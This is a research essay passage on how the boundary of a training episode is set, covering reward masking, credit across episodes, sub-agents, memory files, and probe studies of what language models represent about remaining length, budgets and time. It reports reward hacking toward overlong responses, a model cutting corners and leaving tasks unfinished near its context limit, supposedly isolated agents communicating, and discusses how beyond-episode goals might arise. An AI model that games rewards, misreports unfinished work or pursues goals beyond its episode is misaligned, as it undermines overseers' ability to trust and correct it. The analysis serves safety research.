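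Masking truncated responses can make them more common. When the Skywork developers left these responses out of the calculation altogether, accuracy on finished answers rose, but so did the share of truncated responses, and the overall score fell. Training still penalised wrong answers but not unfinished ones, so it favoured running over the length limit rather than finishing with a wrong answer. The developers called this a form of reward hacking and used no mask in their final method. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) also reports more overlong responses with masking and no benefit, possibly because many of those responses were repetitive.

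The size of the limit may explain part of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking helped at 8,000 tokens, unlike the Skywork experiments, but that training without it worked better at 32,000. A short limit cuts off much good reasoning, while masking at a longer limit mostly removes unproductive responses, as *Part I* (2025) suggests for 20,000 tokens. Developers of tool-using agents have also made opposite choices. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks runs that exceed the turn limit, partly to avoid discouraging long exploration, while *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) gives a search agent a reward of −1 if it runs out of turns without submitting an answer.

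Masking may also help a model work beyond its training limit, as partial-episode bootstrapping did for Hopper. *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, a coding model, could use 64,000 tokens after training with 32,000, which its developers credit to masking. Masking works differently from bootstrapping, though, because it only withholds a penalty and doesn't estimate what the rest of the response would have earned. Other evidence is weaker. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small coding models with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, then doubled the limit for testing. After training with either of two methods that didn't use masking, the smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained nothing from the extra tokens. After training with a method that masked some truncated responses, it went from 23.3% to 24.0%. But this model hadn't gained from the extra tokens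 before training either, so training without masking may not have reduced its ability to use them. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, gained a little from the extra tokens with all three methods. Li and colleagues also found that a tight limit early in training had lasting effects that raising the limit later barely repaired. The Skywork model, by contrast, wrote longer and better answers once its developers raised the limit.

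### Giving the model a countdown

In these methods the limit affects the reward, but the model doesn't have to receive it as an input. A language model can in principle count what it has written, which is enough if the limit never changes. Researchers have begun to measure what models encode about the length remaining. Developers can also supply this information directly. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts markers into a model's reasoning to show how much of its budget remains, from seven eighths down to one eighth in steps of one eighth. Its tests used budgets from 500 to 10,000 tokens, so counting from the start would not tell the model when to stop.

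Some commercial models also receive a countdown. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 automatically receive the size of their context window, the amount of text they can work with at once, and an update on the remaining space after each tool call. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 do not, but developers can give them a separate token budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes this budget as advisory, since the model sees a running countdown but can exceed the budget to complete an action. A different setting enforces a hard limit on each request.

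A model that receives a countdown may still misjudge how much is left. Fortune (2025) reported on tests by the AI company Cognition, which found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made quicker decisions as it approached the limit of its context window. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it underestimated its remaining space, even when it had plenty. As with Hopper's dive, behaviour changed as the end seemed to approach. But Sonnet 4.5 also began to summarize its work, and a summary is mostly useful to whoever reads it after the work has stopped. We can't tell from its use of the countdown whether the model learned to write summaries because they earned reward within the episode or because it gave some weight to what happened afterwards.

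## Which boundary would a model have to represent?

A countdown shows how much of a model's context or budget is left, but not which later results the training algorithm will use to compute an update. Those results determine where the incentivized episode ends. Two training runs could give a model exactly the same tokens, yet one might credit its actions with results from the next minute and the other with results from the next month.

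A model can therefore track the boundary only through things that tend to accompany it, such as a reset of the environment, an end marker or an exhausted budget. The model doesn't need to track the boundary exactly, because a goal that stopped earlier, say at the end of the current reply, would still be a within-episode goal. The risk comes from markers that fall later than the real boundary, and from markers that stay the same when developers change the calculation behind them.

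### One for today or ten for tomorrow

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an agent that makes one choice a day. It can defect, taking a reward of 1 for itself, or cooperate, giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode, but whether the incentives from training stop at the end of the day depends on the learning algorithm.

Take a plain policy gradient, which adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that followed it, and suppose it counts only the same day's reward. Let $p$ be the probability of cooperating. Whatever the agent does today, it can expect $10p$ from yesterday's agent, so cooperating brings $10p$ on average and defecting brings $10p + 1$. If a single number sets $p$ through the usual S-shaped function, the expected change in that number is proportional to

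$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,10p - (10p + 1)\,\big] = -p(1-p)$$

The gift drops out and the agent learns to defect. If the algorithm also credited each choice with the next day's reward, the bracket would equal 9 and the agent would learn to cooperate. The agent's environment and rewards would be the same in both cases.

Carlsmith wondered whether an unexpectedly good day might still reinforce whatever policy had led to it. A good day does reinforce the action the agent takes that day, but this applies to cooperation and defection alike, so the effect cancels out over many days if each day's choice is independent of the previous day's.

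Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran a test of this kind with smaller payoffs. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot see.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | ½ |
| Defected | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point now and loses it a full point on the next step. Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, which they set to ignore all future reward. The agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers call the incentive to cooperate "hidden" in this case, because it exists in the environment but the algorithm does not respond to it.

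Q-learning gave a less consistent result. This algorithm keeps an average of the reward each action has earned and usually picks the action with the higher average. The tested version ignored future reward and chose at random a tenth of the time. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated on most steps, about 80–90% of them in the runs that Krueger and colleagues discuss in detail. The agent in these runs started with an artificial memory of having defected for a reward of −½, and its first step followed a cooperative move. Without some such start, the agent always learned to defect.

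The agent could end up cooperating because its successive moves were correlated. It tended to repeat itself, so most of its cooperative moves followed other cooperative moves and earned 0. When the average for defecting rose above the average for cooperating, the agent switched, earned ½ once, and then earned −½ for each further defection until it switched back. In the cooperative runs both averages settled near −0.07, which is enough to work out how often the agent cooperated. For defecting, an average of −0.07 means that about 43% of defections followed a cooperative move. For cooperating, it means that about 7% of cooperative moves followed a defection. Over a long run the agent must switch equally often in each direction, so if it cooperates a fraction $q$ of the time,

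$$0.43\,(1-q) = 0.07\,q, \qquad q \approx 0.86$$

The agent behaved as if it were choosing moves to benefit itself later, even though no update had credited a move with its effect on the next step.

Population-based training adds an outer layer of selection. It trains many agents in parallel and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth at fixed intervals. Krueger and colleagues ranked the agents by their reward on the last step of each interval and still trained them with short-sighted REINFORCE between replacements. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated. The reason is fairly clear when an interval lasts several steps. An agent that has been cooperating reaches the last step with better payoffs available, so selection is more likely to copy it.

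But cooperation also appeared when selection happened after every step. In a worked example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0 until one defects and earns ½. Selection then replaces another agent with a copy of the defector. On the next step the copy earns ½, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −½. If we continue the example by the same rule, both defectors earn −½ on the third step, less than the cooperators' 0, and copies of cooperators start to replace them. Correlation again explains the result, since an agent that cooperates now has probably been cooperating and so gets the better payoffs. When Krueger and colleagues instead used REINFORCE in the outer layer to maximize total reward over the last $T$ steps, cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1.

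They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates agents among copies of the environment so that each cooperative move benefits a different agent. This reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer layer, although it still reached 20% in some runs with ten agents and one-step intervals. Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more.

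In the REINFORCE test, the whole policy was one adjustable number with no input. Such an agent cannot represent a day or a future, yet one training method led it to behaviour that served only the current step, and another led it to behaviour that also served later steps. More capable systems could also face outer layers of selection. Carlsmith imagines developers who have 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the final game. That would favour an agent that sacrificed earlier games to win the last, if it had a way to do so. Researchers who try several training methods and keep the most successful also apply loose selection, but Carlsmith expects this to be much weaker than the pressure from gradient updates.

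### Is the incentivized episode a confused concept?

Carlsmith introduces the incentivized episode as a span of time beyond which, by definition, training doesn't directly press a model to care about consequences. A reader who commented under that section objected that we can know by definition which events influence the updates, but not which goals the updates encourage, and suggested the name "incentivizing episode" instead. Suppose developers had excellent tools for reading a network's internal states and rewarded any activity that indicated concern for the distant future. Every reward would fall within the episode, but training would still press for a beyond-episode goal about as directly as possible.

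The same pressure could arise by accident, as long as models that do well within the episode are more likely to care about what comes later. The reader compared this to keeping a number $x$ small, which also keeps $x^2$ small even if one is only adjusting $x$.

The objection is right about what a definition can establish. It weakens Carlsmith's most prominent reason for doubting that beyond-episode goals will arise naturally, which is that the gradients, by definition, do not directly favour them. Whether the gradients favour such goals indirectly is an empirical question. The span is still useful to know, because if results after a reset never count in the model's favour, a plan that succeeds only after the reset gets no credit for its success. Developers can often check whether those results count by looking at how their algorithm assigns credit.

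The reader also held that we can be sure of only one boundary, the end of training, since no later consequence can influence an update. The daily task partly supports this, because today's gift raises tomorrow's reward, which enters tomorrow's update. Read literally, Carlsmith's causal test would make the episode longer than a day even for the algorithm that learns to defect, though Carlsmith clearly wants it to last one day in that case. A modest repair is to ask whether a later result counts for or against the action that caused it, or the policy behind that action. Tomorrow's reward favours giving under population-based training, but under plain policy gradients it only changes the size of tomorrow's update. The repaired concept serves Carlsmith's purpose but is harder to apply, because correlations like the one in Q-learning are easy to miss in a description of an algorithm.

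### Time on the clock and time in the model's input

Carlsmith measures the incentivized episode in calendar time. A model in training is more likely to encounter time in other units, such as steps of a simulation or tokens in a conversation, which Carlsmith calls model time. The two can differ. If developers pause training over a weekend, two days pass on the calendar but no time passes in the simulation. A coin episode of 600 steps might take ten minutes at one simulator speed and thirty seconds at twenty times that speed. If a user replies to an assistant after three days, the reply directly follows the assistant's last message, and without a timestamp the model has no sign of the gap.

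A model might therefore learn to finish a task within 100 clicks or keystrokes without learning how many hours training allows. It is unclear how this limit would translate into calendar time once the model understood its situation better or worked outside the simulation. Carlsmith takes this uncertainty as some reason to expect goals with longer time horizons.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes a training run with limits of both kinds. Each attempt at a task has a token budget, and an attempt that exhausts it ends without any reward for correctness. Each attempt also has a clock deadline that depends on the task. The software discards attempts that miss the deadline, so the model isn't trained on them. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, and around 2% took more than an hour. In roughly one in five training steps,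 at least one attempt had taken over six hours.

The Beam model receives an effort setting that controls its token budget, so it has some information about that limit. But a slow program can run for hours and return only a few tokens, so the token count is a poor guide to the deadline.

Training also continued while slow attempts were still running. The developers loaded new weights into the model after every update without interrupting its work, so an attempt could begin under one version of the model and finish under another. On average, the tokens used for training came from a version five updates old. "Before my next update" and "before the end of this attempt" therefore describe different boundaries.

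### Where the boundary falls for language models

In pre-training, the natural episode is a document, or perhaps the prediction of a single token. Carlsmith warns against choosing the single token, because training favours calculations that help predict later tokens as well as the next one. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, calculations at later positions use the results of calculations at earlier ones, so training on an error in predicting a later token also changes how the network calculates at earlier positions.

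Developers usually pack several documents into one context to save computing time. Whether this sensitivity crosses from one document into another depends on a mask, which limits what each position can read. The Beam developers joined documents with end markers, cut the result into sequences of about 16,000 tokens and masked everything outside the current document. Beam's updates respond to later tokens in the same document, or in the same piece of it when the document is too long for one sequence. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that masking gave the best results in its baseline, but that it was worth turning off for related documents stitched together. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), models that could read across documents needed more documents before training converged, and blocking reading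 across documents removed the difference. So the end of a document is a boundary for the updates in some runs and not in others. In all of these runs the text already exists and the model's predictions don't affect what comes next, so the updates respond to how useful a calculation is later in the text, not to the consequences of an action.

**Multi-turn tasks.** Agents often receive only one reward for a whole series of turns, so an episode can span many messages. A single message still looks like a natural episode for a chatbot or an agent, because it finishes with an end marker and then someone else responds. In the setup in *EPO* (2025), all the turns share one reward, and the algorithm adds up their losses before it changes the weights, so even the update from the first message depends on the result of the whole task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how such algorithms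 assign credit, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns.

**Context summaries.** When an agent's history outgrows its context window, the software can replace the history with a summary so the agent can continue. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes summarizing the history once it passes 80,000 tokens, and sometimes discarding it and restarting. To the model, this looks much like a new episode, and *ReSum* (2025) calls each stretch between summaries a training episode. But ReSum's algorithm computes one reward from the final answer and gives every stretch the same credit, so the updates depend on the result of the entire task. *ECHO* (2026) describes the numbering of such stretches as "only bookkeeping".

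In *ReSum*, a separate model writes the summaries, and the agent's training leaves that model unchanged. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to write their own. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the rest of the agent's work, and an agent can write up to three summaries per task, so a good result can reinforce something the agent wrote three contexts earlier. With the same agent doing the work, changing the summarizer raised the score on a set of software tasks from 49.0% to 55.5%. This training would discourage a model from treating the end of its context as the end of the episode, because such a model would have no reason to write a good summary. The developers of GLM-5.2, a large open model, used CompactionRL in its training. *RECAP* (2026) adds a separate learning signal for each summary, because the final reward gives little information about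 which summaries helped.

**Sub-agents.** Some systems divide a task among several agents. A sub-agent's natural episode is its own assignment, and its prompt may specify exactly where that ends. The prompts in *AOrchestra* (2026) give the current step and the number remaining, and one includes a warning that a sub-agent will lose its work if it runs out of steps before finishing. Which results affect the training updates depends on which agents are learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 sub-agents, first with the sub-agents' weights frozen and then by training them jointly. While a sub-agent's weights are frozen, its results affect only the training of the agent that directs it.

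Credit can also pass between agents. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents take turns, and each learns only from its own turns but passes a share of the credit back to the agent before it. Suppose three agents act once each, the final reward is 1, and each passes back half of what it receives. The last agent keeps ½, the middle one ¼ and the first ⅛, and the algorithm discards the remaining ⅛. The first agent's updates therefore depend on a result that arrives two turns after it has finished acting. Developers can also be wrong about which runs are separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another.

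**Meta-learning across episodes.** Here developers deliberately extend credit past the unit they call an episode. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave an agent up to three attempts at the same task and called each attempt an episode. After a failure the agent writes a reflection, which it can read during the next attempt. The return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

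$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from the rest of the same attempt, $N$ is the number of attempts, and the sum adds the discounted reward from later ones. The discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ was 0.6. If an agent fails twice and then earns 1, and we ignore discounting within attempts, its actions in the second attempt receive a credit of 0.6 and those in the first receive 0.36. Ordinary training would give them nothing. The agent can therefore profit from using an early attempt to explore. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the success rate rose by 11 percentage points on a box-pushing puzzle, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

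*MAGE* (2026) bases its updates on the reward from the final episode in a series, much like Carlsmith's StarCraft example. Training horizons can still be short even when they span several episodes. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also trains across episodes, but the base model's 32,000-token context limits how much experience it can cover.

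A model with a memory file can save notes for later sessions, and each session looks like an episode. If developers delete the file between sessions, the boundary may well lie there. If the file persists during training, a useful note resembles the gift to the next day's agent, since writing it uses tokens now and helps only later. An algorithm that credits each session only with its own reward gives the model no direct reason to write the note, and a length penalty would discourage it. The method that Jiang and colleagues used has the opposite effect, because it trains each reflection on the reward from the next attempt. Even without such a method, an outer layer of selection or a correlation between sessions could favour useful notes, as it favoured cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The model would find the same file in all the cases where it persists, so it could not use the file's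 presence to tell them apart.

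## What do current language models represent about their place in an episode?

A model's input may not show which later results will affect its training. The model can more easily determine other facts about its position, such as how much of its answer is left to write, how much of a token budget remains, or how much time has passed. Researchers have looked for representations of all three in language models, and the evidence is strongest for answer length.

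### How much of the answer is left

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) uses linear probes, which are trained to predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. A probe this simple can do little calculation of its own, so if it predicts the quantity well, the activations must already contain information about it in an accessible form.

If an answer has $T$ tokens, the number still to come after token $t$ is

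$$r_t = T - t$$

Merzouk and colleagues trained two probes. The Completion Length Probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and predicts $T$. Subtracting one for each token written turns this prediction into a countdown. The Remaining Count Probe reads the activations at every token and predicts $r_t$ without receiving $t$ as an input. If the Completion Length Probe predicts 250 tokens for a 200-token answer, its countdown will be about 50 too high throughout, whereas the Remaining Count Probe's error can shrink as the model writes.

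The baseline always guesses the dataset's median, which is the best that any single fixed guess can do. The main tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets. In two of the datasets the model counts up or down between 0 and a given number no larger than 300, so the prompt fixes the length of the answer. The other five contain ordinary questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average errors in tokens, taken over every position in the answers, were:

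| Dataset | Median guess | Countdown from the first estimate | Remaining Count Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with reasoning) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
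| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Before the answer began, the Completion Length Probe's error on the five ordinary datasets was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's, depending on the model and dataset. The Remaining Count Probe's range was 0.52 to 0.89. That probe beat the median guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset tested, and it beat the countdown by more than a token in 13. In those 13, the activations during the answer contained information about its length that the first estimate did not include.

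Some of the early estimate comes from obvious features of the question. On GSM8K, the median guess for Llama's total length was off by 58.7 tokens. A simple statistical model using only the prompt's length and wording reduced this error to 50.5, and the probe reduced it to 42.3. The error could not reach zero, because the model samples its words partly at random and its answers to the same question vary in length. When Merzouk and colleagues generated ten new answers to each question, the typical spread was 30 to 35 tokens. Probes they trained on shuffled lengths did hardly better than the median guess, so the result depends on matching the activations to the right answers.

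Probes trained on ordinary questions often worked on other datasets, doing better than a baseline of guessing the new dataset's median in 29 of 44 tests. Probes trained on the counting tasks beat that baseline in only 2 of 28 tests, both on the other counting task. A probe for counting can apparently rely on something as narrow as the number in the prompt.

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" when they are about to revise their work. Llama never did this on the GSM8K test questions, so the researchers used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which did it 55 times in 1,287 answers. At these tokens, the Remaining Count Probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens, whereas it fell by 0.7 at comparable positions in other answers. The model may be revising its estimate because it has more work to do, or the probe may have learned only that "Wait" tends to come long before the end. The estimates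 themselves were also poor. In one answer that the researchers chose as an illustration, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained.

Merzouk and colleagues also pushed Llama's activations along the direction the probe had found. At one layer late in the network, this changed the average length of a GSM8K answer from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on which way and how hard they pushed. At two earlier layers, many of the pushes damaged the text or kept the model writing until the software cut it off. The experiment didn't include pushes in random directions for comparison, so the effect on length may not be specific to the probe's direction. It also doesn't show that the model uses the estimate without intervention. To test that, researchers would have to remove or replace the natural activity along this direction and see whether the model still stopped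 at the right time.

### Why the missing answers matter

Merzouk and colleagues stopped generation at 1,024 tokens and excluded every answer that reached this limit because its full length was unknown. For Llama, this removed almost no answers on GSM8K, about 15% on MATH, and about a third on OpenThoughts. The results therefore don't show whether a model can detect that its answer will exceed the limit.

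These answers would have been the most interesting ones for a study of episodes. A model normally stops by producing an end marker, and the content of its answer largely determines when. A cutoff happens regardless of what the model is doing, just as the coin world resets after ten minutes even if the model is reaching for a coin. A model's estimate of its own stopping point could therefore be excellent but contain no information about such a limit. The prompts in this experiment didn't mention the limit, so the model had no evident way to represent it.

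The exclusion may also have made the probes look slightly better. Any answer in the data that reached token 1,000 had at most 24 tokens left, so a probe that detected the model's position could learn something about the cutoff from how the researchers selected the answers.

A better test would vary the limit. If the limit were always 8,000 tokens, the distance to the cutoff at position $t$ would be $8{,}000 - t$, so a probe that recovered the model's position would seem to recover the limit as well. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, announced in the prompt or learned in training, researchers could compare activations at the same position and check whether they reflected the different distances to the cutoff, including in answers that were about to overrun.

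### Progress through longer reasoning

The fraction of a task already completed is another measure of position. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard divided three small models' reasoning on mathematics problems into ten equal parts and trained probes to tell which part a token came from. On reasoning of up to about 16,000 tokens, the probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The best probe was off by about one part on average.

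On longer reasoning traces, the accuracy of the best probe for Qwen3-4B fell from 36% to 21%, and that of the probes for DeepScaleR-1.5B fell from around 30% to 13%, close to chance. One would expect such a drop if the probes relied on token position. In the training data, any trace that had reached token 14,000 was at least 85% complete, but a 30,000-token trace is less than half complete at that point. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues accept that token position and typical length may account for part of the signal.

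They also trained the models to write their progress as a percentage at intervals during their reasoning. On mathematics, the best version's estimates were off by an average of 16 percentage points, which was more accurate than estimates based on position and typical length. But on a set of logic and spatial puzzles, those simple estimates were often more accurate than the models'.

A much better estimate of the fraction completed was possible. When Qwen3-4B continued the same partial solution eight times, the fractions implied by the different endings deviated from their average by only 2.7 points. Chance variation in length therefore explains only part of the model's error.

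### A place in a list

Probes can find information that a model never uses. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the internal state of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, and checking what it writes next. Each image was a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape. For example, when asked for the letter inside every heart, the model lists the letters from left to right, so it has to keep track of which ones it has already given.

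The model could keep its place in the list by counting its answers, by remembering which panels it has used, or by marking the last panel it reached. To find out which, the researchers copied the activations at a comma in one run into a second run that was about to start its list. The first run had just answered from panels 2 and 4. In the second run's image, the hearts were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the copied activations held a count of two, the second run would skip two hearts and answer from panel 3. If they held the set of used panels, 2 and 4, it would answer from panel 1. If they marked panel 4 as the last one reached, it would answer from panel 6.

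With activations from layer 20 of 36, the model answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, so it represented its position in the sequence as something like "done up to panel 4". Gandikota and colleagues call this a cursor. Activations from layers 13 to 18 mostly produced the answer that a count predicted, so the model also counted its answers as a step towards working out its position. It recalculates the cursor from the text it has written each time it needs one. When the researchers blocked attention from the last comma to the answer before it, the model repeated that answer in about two thirds of cases.

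The model next chooses the nearest unused match to the right of the cursor, goes back if the only unused matches are to the left, and stops if there are none. Changing the output of a few components at the last letter made a finished list continue in every case and an unfinished one stop in 96.8% of cases. This is good evidence that the model uses its place in a list, but the list ends because the matches run out, so the model doesn't need a clock or token limit to end it.

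### Position within a budget

The clearest evidence about external limits comes from commercial models that receive their real limits as text and so don't have to infer them. Some Claude models, for example, get a countdown of their remaining context. In Anthropic's example, the model receives a message after a tool call showing that it has used 35,000 of its 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 left.

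Anthropic also offers task budgets, which give the model a countdown of the tokens left for a task. An agent's software often resends the whole conversation with each request, but the budget counts only material that is new to the model. For example, if a model with a budget of 100,000 tokens writes 5,000, receives a tool result of 2,800 and writes another 4,000, it has 88,200 left, however much old text the software has resent. If developers resend the conversation and also reduce the budget themselves, the countdown falls too fast and the model finishes early. The model therefore seems to rely on the figure it receives, even though its input contains enough information to show that the figure is wrong.

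A developer's setting can also restart the countdown in the middle of a task. When software replaces an agent's history with a summary, the server no longer has a record of how much budget the agent has used. Unless the developer passes on the remaining amount, the agent gets its full budget again.

Models also compare their token budget with the work ahead. According to Anthropic, when Claude is given 20,000 tokens for a coding task that would take hours, it may refuse, attempt a much smaller version, or stop early with a partial result. This behaviour requires at least a rough estimate of how many tokens the task will take, and the probe results make it plausible that models form such estimates for single answers. The length of a long agentic task is harder to estimate because it also depends on what the tools return.

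Cognition noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried when it was near the limit of its context window, which is the best-known change in behaviour near a limit. In *The model that learned to worry*, a newsletter piece about Cognition's findings, fischerafael adds that the model's underestimates of its remaining space were oddly precise. Cognition stopped the hurrying by enabling a window of a million tokens but using no more than 200,000 of them. The amount of text the model could use had not grown, so its behaviour apparently depended on where it took the limit to be.

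Anthropic met the same problem, which it calls "context anxiety", while building software for long coding sessions. Summarizing the earlier conversation so that Sonnet 4.5 could continue was not enough to prevent it, so the engineers had to clear the context completely and start a new agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 did not show the behaviour, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" from then on.

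Anthropic's documentation lists Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, among the models that automatically receive a countdown. Opus 4.5 may therefore have stopped hurrying because it had no countdown to react to, rather than because it had a better sense of its limits. Testing both models with the same countdown, and then both without one, would help separate the two explanations.

### Time on the clock

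A calendar limit is harder to represent, because tokens are a poor measure of hours. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, write the relation between the two as

$$T_{\text{wall}} = T_{\text{tok}} \times V$$

where $T_{\text{wall}}$ is time on the clock, $T_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens and $V$ is the number of seconds per token. While a model is writing, $V$ is fairly steady, so 2,000 tokens take about twice as long as 1,000. While it waits for a user, $V$ could be almost anything. A short message may have taken an hour to write, and a long one may have been pasted in a second.

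To test whether models can use this relation, Wang and colleagues showed them 300 pairs of chatbot conversations and asked which response had taken longer to generate. In some versions of the task they added timestamps, and in some of those the timestamps contradicted the text, so that the longer response had taken less time. They counted an answer as correct there if it followed the timestamps. The results for three of the six models, in percent correct, were:

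| Model | No timestamps | Timestamps agree with length | Timestamps contradict length | Contradictory timestamps and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.8 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.8 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model) | 91.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

All the models' answers reflected, to some extent, that longer text takes longer to write. Only the reasoning models reliably stopped applying that rule when a clock contradicted it. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models have some awareness of time passing, but the task supports a weaker conclusion, because the models were judging finished conversations between other people and other models. A person with no sense of time could do just as well by reading the transcripts. In the terms used for situational awareness, the test measures general information about how chatbots work rather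 than self-locating knowledge of how long the model itself has been running.

Wang and colleagues found that models gave shorter answers when a user said they were in a hurry, without losing accuracy, and adjusted how much they reasoned in a navigation game with increasing time pressure. In the question-answering test, though, the urgency came from the user's words, and a model can respond to "quickly" without tracking time.

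*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between reasoning about time in the world and estimating how long one's own work takes. Results have been less encouraging on tests where real time matters than on the transcript comparisons. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether 18 models could decide when to repeat a tool call after some time had passed between messages. If a user asks again about a train's departure an hour after the agent looked it up, the agent should check for delays, but after ten seconds the old result will do. The models often failed to take the gap into account, sometimes relying on stale results and sometimes repeating calls unnecessarily.

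Models also have difficulty with deadlines. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer with a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The experiment assumed that agents produced 150 words a minute, so they could have estimated the elapsed time from the length of the conversation. Some agents received only the total time at the start, while others also received the remaining time at every turn. Comparing the two groups separates the ability to keep track of a deadline from the ability to act on one. The study found that the models' adaptation to deadlines was fragile.

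One response is to give the model the time rather than expect the model to infer it. *ChronoState* (2026) describes a way to feed elapsed time into a language model as a separate hidden number, without changing the model's weights or adding text to the prompt. The number is meant to help the model decide whether old information is still usable, which it can't tell from the order of the tokens alone.

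The current date raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A model's training text ends some time before people use the model, so without a date in its input it can at best infer that an unknown number of months have passed. Such a model could hardly represent an incentivized episode that ended on 1 July as ending on 1 July. It would have to rely on a more readily available cue, such as the end of the conversation.

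### What the model might be counting towards

A model could represent how far it is from its own stopping point, a limit imposed from outside, or the unit over which training rewards it. These are easy to confuse because they often coincide. When a chatbot finishes a reply in training, it has usually reached its own stopping point, is approaching any token limit, and is due to be rewarded.

There is good evidence that models represent roughly how many tokens remain before they stop, at least in models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and answers of up to about a thousand tokens. For reasoning many thousands of tokens long, the signal is weaker, and more of it may reflect position alone. It is still unclear whether models use this signal to decide when to stop. The cursor in Qwen3-VL is the best evidence that a model acts on its place in an answer, but it marks how far the model has got rather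 than how many tokens remain.

There is also good evidence that models represent an external limit when it appears in their input. Deployed models adjust their work to a stated budget, even when that budget is wrong. The evidence is much weaker for limits a model would have to infer, such as a cutoff it encountered only in training or a deadline on a clock it cannot read.

None of the experiments tests whether models have a concept of the rewarded unit. The countdowns in Anthropic's products run during ordinary use, where the end of the context window need not coincide with any reward. To test for the concept, researchers would have to change the rewarded span, keep every visible limit the same, and check whether the model represents the difference. A model that recognizes it is being tested or trained would be closer to having the concept, but it could still be wrong about where credit for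 its actions stops.

The results also don't show that any model has a goal that uses information about its place in the episode. Sonnet 4.5's hurrying is consistent with both a goal that ends at the limit and one that continues past it. Researchers could distinguish these by offering a model a choice between a small gain before a limit and a larger one after it, provided the model understood that both were real. The experiments on length, budgets and clocks didn't offer that choice, and measured only what models represent about the limit or how they behave as it approaches.

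## Which comes first in training, the goal or the knowledge of being trained?

A language model is usually trained on descriptions of reinforcement-learning episodes long before it takes part in one. But when it receives its first reward, it may not yet know that those descriptions apply to it. A goal that forms before the model makes this connection can't refer to the current episode, because the model doesn't yet have a concept of the episode it is in. Researchers made predictions about whether the goal or this knowledge comes first well before they could measure it.

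### Predictions from 2022 and 2023

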